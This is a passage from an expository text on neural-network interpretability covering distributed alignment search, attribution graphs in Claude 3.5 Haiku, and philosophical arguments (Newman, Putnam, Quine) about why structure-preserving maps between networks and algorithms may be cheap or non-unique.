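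The adder example assumes that the researcher knows where to look. Trying one group of neurons after another is slow, and it can miss a variable that is spread across neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

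$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2 .$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first input's value with the source's should give "true and true", so the output should be "true". But if we replace the base's $h_1$ with the source's, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

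The hidden neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every swap works. The first test failed only because it used the wrong axes, which made the network seem not to keep its inputs apart.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds suitable axes by training.

1. The researcher writes down the simple model, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
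2. The network processes a base input and a source input, and the rotation matrix $R$ rotates both activation vectors.
3. The coordinates assigned to the chosen variable take their values from the source, all other coordinates keep their values from the base, and the inverse of $R$ rotates the vector back:
$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$
Here $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix.
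4. The remaining layers run on $h'$, and the researcher compares the output with the simple model's answer to the same swap.
5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the right answer more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

DAS leaves the network's weights fixed, so it can't teach the network anything new, but the search might still exploit chance patterns in the network. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, it couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The restriction to rotations also matters, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network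 to any algorithm.

### An equality that is there and an entailment that is not

In the classic DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural simple model of this task has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does.

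In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for this model in the first hidden layer, while searching through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. By the third layer, DAS scored no better than chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons. An alternative simple model that stored only the identity of the first object scored close to chance in every layer.

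The second experiment is closer to the subject of labels because it concerns words that imply other words. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The simple model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

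DAS again reached 100% when testing for a variable meaning "this word implies that one", this time in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But the subspace it found seems to hold the two words themselves, and the model seems to work out later whether "taxi" implies "car". Geiger and colleagues trained another rotation to see whether the variable had parts, and could swap the identity of the first word inside it with an IIA of up to 98%. Swapping both words also changes whatever the model infers from them, which explains the perfect score.

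The same check gave a different result on the equality network. Attempts to find the first object's identity inside the "left pair matches" variable scored 51%, about the same as guessing. That network had replaced the objects with the relation between them. All of these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotations, so they may be slightly too high.

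### Counting months in tens

DAS also works on larger language models. As described earlier, Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as a loop, and previous work found the same for months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same model answers "what month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a circle.

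Their simple model has a starting month, a number of months to add and a resulting month. If the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April", replacing the base's starting month with the source's should make the network answer "December". Just before one component of layer 18, swaps of the starting month and of the number to add both succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the rate for the result reached nearly 100%. The network therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number at that point. But at the position in the text where this happens, probes couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

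Feucht and colleagues found that the model does ordinary addition instead. August is the eighth month, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to "February". They showed this by moving activations between different kinds of question:

- Moving them from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.
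- Moving them from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14. This kind of swap gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those in which the model unexpectedly added 100 and answered 114.
- Two questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers. A model that had stored only the resulting month couldn't do this.

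This account also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap into an addition problem revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, such as 30, into a month.

The labels "August" and "February" are accurate here, and the model reaches the right month 82% of the time for up to twelve months ahead. But to get from one to the other, it uses a number that doesn't correspond to any month. Someone who inferred from the circle how the model counts would have been wrong, much as a high similarity score can mislead someone about which inferences a network supports.

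A search doesn't guarantee a high score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the "carry" in four-digit arithmetic, using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. In two versions of one model, the swap produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new cases. The models might still store the carry in another layer or in a form that no rotation isolates.

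### Dallas, Texas and Austin

DAS starts from a variable and looks for it in the network. Researchers with labelled features start from the features instead and ask whether they affect one another as their labels suggest. A standard SAE is a poor tool for this because it computes all its features in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which also describes activity as a few features from a large dictionary but predicts the outputs of the network's neuron layers from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones, so features in earlier layers can drive features in later ones.

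The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its weight to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow between them has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

For example, if "Dallas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "Texas", it adds 1.5 to the input of "Texas". The graph treats attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as fixed, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one word and not another. It also includes "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce.

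*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, with a dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would reason that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might instead have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

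In the graph, "Dallas" features excited "Texas" features, which together with "say a capital" features promoted "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

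In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate concept. They found the "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying the values from the other run. It is good evidence that "Texas" plays the role its label implies, because the model names the capital of whatever replaces it.

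However, "Texas" in this experiment is a label for several features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped by hand, including one that fires on text about law and government in Texas. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, which guards against adjusting the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

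Grouping features by hand makes it hard to know how far a result extends beyond one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The group that represents "Texas" in a question about capitals may likewise differ from the group that represents it in a question about football.

The method also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that the published cases are a biased sample of the successes. Even in those cases, the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does.

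Some of the confirmation is also weaker than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if the graph contains an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. The real test is whether the effect continues to a later feature C and the output. Across 20 prompts, the influence the graph assigned to pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of silencing the first feature in each pair. The match was good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over several layers.

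### What addition does to labels

As with the adder, a person would expect Haiku to add two-digit numbers in particular steps. To add 36 and 59 on paper, someone adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku instead uses parallel paths. One path works out that the answer ends in 5, others estimate its size, and the model combines the results to get 95.

The interventions only roughly support the claim that features act on one another as the concepts imply. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is what we would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

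Tests on addition also exposed mistakes in the labels. One feature seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of text that activated it. Ameisen and colleagues then plotted its activity over all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that few other subjects allow. The feature turned out to mean "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The first label implies that it should fire for 2 + 3, but it doesn't.

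### Unit tests for concepts

The features for "Texas" and "capital" each contribute to an answer. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick examined whether the parts of a combined concept do the same. They wrote four tests for networks based on requirements from Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts are made of parts, apply to things in the world, and cause thought and behaviour. Like a programmer's unit tests, each one checks a single requirement.

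The images showed simple shapes with three properties: layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal layout of ovals with clean strokes. The tests covered five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of images.

| Test | What a network must do | Result |
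|---|---|---|
| Grounding | change its answer correctly when only one property of the image changes | about 98% correct |
| Types | represent "vertical" so consistently that a probe trained on some classes works on others | about 75% correct on new classes in the hardest version |
| Modularity | keep shape and stroke readable after researchers delete layout | mostly passed |
| Causation | lose the ability to tell classes apart by layout after researchers delete layout | all five failed |

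After Lovering and Pavlick deleted layout from the activations, a probe could no longer find it. But the last test failed because the classifier that named the images still distinguished classes that differed only in layout, at a rate far above chance. It must have relied on a part of the activations that the probe had not read.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a single item alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and use only the "dax" item to choose a name. This resembles Smith's dictionary with a feature for "blue square" and none for "blue". The labels "oval" and "horizontal" would be accurate, but the network would not use either feature to decide whether to call something a dax.

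The deletion method could also be at fault. It removed one direction in activation space, and the same information might have survived in others. Removing more directions damaged shape and stroke as well as layout. Lovering and Pavlick therefore say they can't tell whether the networks or the deletion method caused the failure.

They also looked for signs that early layers detect the parts and later layers assemble them. Shapes and layouts became readable in earlier layers than whole classes did. But if the parts determined the whole, a network that misclassified an oval as a rectangle should also have misclassified the image to match. On individual images, the two kinds of error seldom matched before the final layer. This isn't decisive either, because both errors may be random when the network doesn't yet distinguish the shapes.

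### Activations the network never visits

Every experiment in this section puts a network into a state that no single input produced. The network may behave oddly in such a state, and its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined this objection in detail in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

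Even a simple swap can produce activations outside the normal range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside the region unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also measured three common methods, including DAS and SAE reconstruction, and in each case the altered activations differed from normal ones by more than the normal variation.

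Another of their examples shows how this can mislead. A small network assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three ReLU units is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two possible activation vectors. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B vector.

| Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
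| first A vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| second A vector | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| either B vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B vector, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B vector, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions appear to succeed, but the first works only by activating unit 3, which no normal input does. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the first intervention had used the network's ordinary route to A.

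Grant and colleagues also show that an altered activation can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. A large and varied set of test cases reduces the risk of missing such effects, but nobody can test every context.

One reply to the objection is that many departures from normal activity are harmless. If the later layers don't use a direction, moving the activity along it can't affect their output. The later layers may also depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, in which case an unusual positive value has the same effect as a common one. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested. It might not affect the claim that a subspace controls the answer, but it could undermine a claim about which neurons produce it.

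Researchers can also train the rotation so that swaps keep activations close to normal. The simple model determines which value each variable should have after a swap. Grant and colleagues collect normal activations with those values, average them, and penalise the rotation for producing activations far from the average. In a test on artificial data, this cut a measure of the distance between altered and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes outside the training data. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues note that smaller departures make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

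This remedy requires normal inputs with the right combination of values. In the adder, the normal input (4, 5, 3) produces the same combination as setting $S$ to 9 while $z$ is 3. The Dallas experiment is harder, because ordinary text almost never places Dallas in California. More generally, if two features always occur together, learning which one matters requires separating them, which creates a state the data doesn't contain.

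The attribution-graph experiments also move the model further from its normal activity than a swap does. To change an answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values or activate new features well above their typical strength. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a small change leaves the rest of it working.

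The best defence of the Dallas result is its specificity. In the three-unit network, an accidental route had an even chance of giving the expected answer because there were only two possible answers. A language model can output tens of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to see how an accidental route would produce "Sacramento".

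## Why a structure-preserving map may be cheap or not unique

Distributed alignment search trains its map until swaps give the predicted answers. If the map is flexible enough, this training might succeed on any network, and a high score would then be evidence about the map rather than the network. Even if a map reflects something real, a different set of labels for the same network could pass all the same tests. A remedy for one of these worries may not address the other.

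### Newman's objection

The worry that structure-preserving maps are too easy to find predates neural networks. In the 1920s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that perception gives us knowledge of the external world's structure and little else. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would be almost no knowledge. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that, by a theorem of logic, the members of any collection of the right size stand in relations with any given structure. If we learn only that some relations with that structure exist, we learn only how many things there are.

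Take the concepts "tabby", "cat", "dog" and "animal", where "tabby" implies "cat" and the other three all imply "animal". Now pick any four features from an SAE. Label feature 5 "tabby", 17 "cat", 58 "dog" and 42 "animal", and define a relation $R$ by listing pairs:

$$R = \{(5,17),\ (5,42),\ (17,42),\ (58,42)\}.$$

If we define $R$ so that one feature bears $R$ to another exactly when the first feature's label implies the second's, the labelling is an isomorphism whatever the four features respond to. Four labels can be assigned to four features in 24 ways, and defining $R$ in this way for any of them makes that labelling an isomorphism.

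This works only because we chose $R$ after choosing the labels. If we instead fix the relation in advance, as inclusion between the sets of inputs that activate the features, at most one of the 24 labellings is an isomorphism, and for four features picked at random there will probably be none. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* describes a similar solution, which is to take relations "in intension", as particular relations with their own nature rather than lists of pairs. Newman expected that Russell's defenders would eventually have to separate important relations from trivial ones, which he thought hard to justify.

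### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as the claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. The atoms in a stone are never arranged in exactly the same way twice, so at four successive moments the stone is in four different states, $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$. If we define A as "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and B as "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the stone goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

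This was a reversal for Putnam. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), nobody had done more than he had to establish computational functionalism, the view that mental states are states of a computation.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sets out the natural reply that the mapping covers only one run. To implement the automaton, the stone would also have to do what the automaton would have done from other starting states. Chalmers added that the automaton's state should have parts, each matching a part of the physical system.

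Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the theorem Sutter and colleagues proved is in effect a stronger version of Putnam's argument, and it holds even under interchange interventions. Such interventions seem ideal for enforcing these demands because every swap tests what would have happened if one part had been different.

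### A map from any network to any algorithm

The theorem says that an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
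4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable in the algorithm a place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when the weights are random. They also tested a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no two that produced the same activation vector. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests that it mostly holds in practice.

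The network that adds three digits shows why the theorem is true. By the second assumption, each activation vector identifies the input that produced it, so the map can turn the vector into a list of coordinates, each of which is a code number for the whole input. One coordinate is assigned to the variable $S$, which is supposed to store $x + y$. A swap puts the source's code in that coordinate and leaves the base's code in the others. No normal run produces such a mismatched list, so the map can be defined to translate it back into any activation vector. It is defined to use one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

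With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 7, 9), one map can translate the mismatched codes into an activation vector that produces 14, as if the network stored $x + y$. Another can translate them into a vector that produces 17, as if it stored $y + z$. Both maps can score 100%, even if the network never adds two of the digits before the third, because each map encodes the expected output for every pair of inputs.

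Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks may store some information in non-linear ways, so a search restricted to linear maps could miss it. But without that restriction, finding a structure-preserving map is not evidence that the network itself has that structure.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but training might never find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with small reversible neural networks as the maps, and made them more complex by adding layers.

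One task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave the ticket to", a model should answer "Anna". The simple algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models with random weights at every size. The two smallest sizes could not do the task even after training.

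The untrained models don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. Their perfect scores are still possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and on those runs the map can supply the answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested maps on the largest model at different stages of training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. A four-layer map did too, except for a dip near step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Something relevant to the task therefore changes during training, and the change shows up in the scores of the simple maps but not the complex ones.

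The task of comparing two pairs of objects gave similar results. Linear maps had shown a difference between the first and third layers. With non-linear maps, that difference disappeared, and IIA exceeded 80% even in untrained networks.

Non-linear maps didn't always succeed, though. They scored about 50%, no better than guessing, for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it scored over 99% on those same examples, so it could memorise a small training set but probably lacked the capacity to memorise a large one. The maps in the proof may often be too complicated to learn.

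### Right answers from wrong labels

A labelling can also be wrong when the map is simple and the network has learned something real. Suppose a system is given two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must determine whether the digits differ. A neural network assigns values $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the images, and a fixed rule outputs their "exclusive or" (XOR), written $c_1 \oplus c_2$, which is 1 when the values differ and 0 when they match. Systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules are called neuro-symbolic. This one is trained only on whether its final answer is correct.

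| Images | Intended values | Reversed values | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Reversing both concept values never changes the output, because $(1 - c_1) \oplus (1 - c_2) = c_1 \oplus c_2$. A network that labels every zero as one and every one as zero therefore still infers the correct output from its concepts every time, even though every label is wrong.

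We can't detect the mistake with interchange interventions, because if we copy $c_1$ from a source into a base, the reversals still cancel out and both labellings predict the same output. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem with labelling truth and falsehood. We can detect the mistake by checking which images produce $c_1 = 1$, which reintroduces the connection to the world that atomists emphasise.

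That check is easy for pictures of digits but would be much harder for a variable such as "the user is lying", because researchers often have no independent record of when users lie.

### Counting the unintended solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls these unintended solutions reasoning shortcuts and shows how to count them. Let $g$ be the true values of the concepts in an input and $h(g)$ the correct answer. A network can assign $g$ to any combination of values that the rule turns into that answer. If $S_{h(g)}$ is the set of such combinations, the number of solutions that always give the right answer is

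$$\prod_g |S_{h(g)}| ,$$

as *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) explains. In the XOR case, there are four possible values of $g$, and two combinations lead to each answer, so there are $2^4 = 16$ solutions. Only one is intended. A network can also choose between these solutions at random and still get every answer right, so the accuracy of the answers can't single out the intended one.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* compares four remedies. Applied to the XOR case, they leave the following numbers of solutions:

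| Added requirement | Solutions left |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction: the assigned values must be enough to recover the true ones | 4 |
| Disentanglement: each value depends only on its own image | 2 |
| A second task: the same values must also give the right answer for "both are 1" | 4 |
| Concept supervision: a person supplies the correct values for one of the four combinations | 8 |
| Disentanglement and the second task | 1 |
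| Disentanglement and concept supervision for one combination | 1 |

Disentanglement rules out every solution except the intended one and its exact reversal. The second task, "both are 1", rules out the reversal because it treats 0 and 1 differently, whereas XOR treats them alike. A richer inferential role leaves fewer ways to get the labels wrong, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to identify concepts by their inferences.

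Of the remedies, concept supervision requires human work, a second task requires a suitable rule, and disentanglement requires knowing which part of the input belongs to which concept. Sorting the inputs correctly isn't enough, since *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes networks whose clusters match the true concepts one to one but have the wrong names.

### Several accounts of one network

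Even without hand-written rules, one network can support many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested two ways of finding an explanation. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. In the experiments, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network's activations. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted it in several subspaces.

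Part of the problem is that causal abstraction can leave the choice of map open. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and a simple model under corresponding interventions may not determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be more than one alignment map between a given network and a given simple model.

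Having several explanations matters less if they are all correct, so the most useful experiments are those where researchers know the right answer. Sutter and colleagues built one from a law of logic:

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \;=\; b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c).$$

The formulas "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" and "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)" always have the same truth value but suggest different algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$" in its second layer, and another to store "$b$" and "$a$ or $c$". With linear maps, each network scored almost perfectly for the algorithm it had been trained to use. The first scored only about 75% for the other algorithm, and the second about 65%. With non-linear maps, almost all of this difference disappeared, so one could no longer tell from the scores which algorithm a network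 used.

Quine's work on translation gives the general form of the problem. Suppose a linguist tries to settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts" by pointing at a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. This favours "rabbit" only if the word the linguist translated as "same" does mean "same". If it means "part of the same animal as", the answer fits "undetached rabbit parts" equally well. Changing the translation of that word makes up for changing the translation of "gavagai", just as reversing $c_2$ makes up for reversing $c_1$.

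Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything speakers would ever say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them right. The XOR case is less serious because looking at the images settles the question. Further tests may likewise decide between many competing explanations of networks.

### Linear maps and parasite features

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones rules out the answer sheets in the proof, and the experiment with the law of logic is good evidence that the restriction helps. But the restriction is only suitable if networks store the relevant variables linearly. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model both stores non-linearly and uses, but they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position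 in the vector's magnitude. A linear search would miss those variables.

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the same layer makes the next verb singular or plural. The model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but a linear map can make it look as if it does.

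Let $g$ be the gender neuron's activation, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let $n$ be the activation along the number direction, so that the model prefers "are" when $n$ is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ starts at −1 for each. The map uses the new coordinates

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - 2g .$$

"The man" then has $u = -1$ and $v = 1$, and "the woman" has $u = 1$ and $v = -3$. With "the man" as the base, replacing its $u$ with the value from "the woman" and translating back gives $n = v + 2u = 3$, so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives $n = -5$, and the model outputs "is". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map ties the two directions together. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature.

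Rotations are harder to exploit because they can't stretch anything. In this example, a rotation could raise $n$ only as far as 0. But if the gender neuron's values were −2 and 2, a 45-degree rotation would raise $n$ to 1, which would make the trick work again. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features exist for linear maps whenever the two directions are clear enough, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

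They also found such features in real models. In Pythia 1B, which has no added neuron, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions made the subject's gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

A more worrying case is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which researchers had proposed as a real variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, and a swap could then change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Addition evidently didn't depend on them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A map could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the signal stands for a carried 1.

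### Fixing the relations in advance

Newman's example suggests a different remedy, choosing the relation or the map before looking at the results. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) takes this approach to the non-linear representation dilemma. Its method replaces parts of a network to produce a smaller model, and the map just reads off the remaining activations. The map cannot adapt to make the swaps succeed, so training cannot introduce an answer sheet or a parasite feature.

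The drawback of fixing the variables in advance is that the researcher has to guess the right ones. The small network that computed "and" with two rotated neurons would fail a test that used the individual neurons as variables, even though a rotation recovers its inputs exactly.

Fixing the relation also doesn't guarantee a unique labelling. If "cat" and "dog" each imply "animal" and nothing else, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" preserves every implication. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add relations that treat the two differently, such as an implication from "tabby" to "cat", or check which inputs activate each feature.

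*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends partial safeguards for maps that researchers don't fully specify. Each variable in the simple model should correspond to its own group of variables in the system, with no overlap. Tests should penalise maps that ignore real causal influences. Researchers should also change several variables at once, because changing one at a time can miss interactions. According to the paper, a complicated enough map could still pass.

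### Simplicity

A preference for simple maps would favour the linear map over the eight-layer one without ruling out non-linear storage. It would also disfavour answer sheets, which have to grow with the number of inputs. The training results support this preference, since the maps needed for a perfect score got simpler as the model learned the task.

But someone has to decide how much complexity to accept for a gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to do this, and note that researchers debated the same question about probes without resolving it. Favoring simple maps also does little to exclude parasite features, because the map in the gender example is only two short equations.

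### Random networks and new inputs

Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. If both networks score 100%, the trained network's score is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. The comparison assumes that the random network lacks what the researcher is looking for, which is safe for a learned skill but less so for information already in the input. The comparison may also miss parasite features, since a random network probably has no clear direction for making verbs plural. The trained network would then score higher even though its "gender" variable was spurious.

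Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples, provided the inputs are new in the right way. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence so far that the trained model contains something the untrained one lacks. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no map exists. In another experiment, the search failed on one of several trained models that could do the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had trained the map badly.

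In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm, because it gives someone complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. Their main point is that the map may still not provide a good explanation, which should predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. It stores whether the left pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the right pair matches. The missing value is easy to calculate, because the right pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree. With a map that does this calculation, the circuit implements the usual algorithm of comparing each pair and then comparing the results. But to change "the left pair matches" and leave "the right pair matches" alone, we would have to rewrite how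 the circuit computes its answer.

Suppose a child has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair separately, they should still be able to do the task when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. The circuit gives no basis for that prediction because it has no separate comparison of the right pair to reuse.

Testing a map on new inputs won't reveal every error. The parasite features worked on test examples not used in training, and the reversed labels in the XOR case give the right answer for every pair of digits.

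## When one system's variables can be translated into another's

A researcher who searches for a map between a network and a set of concepts may find too many. Some theorists have instead asked which concepts must be recoverable from any system that models the same part of the world.

### Two models of one gas

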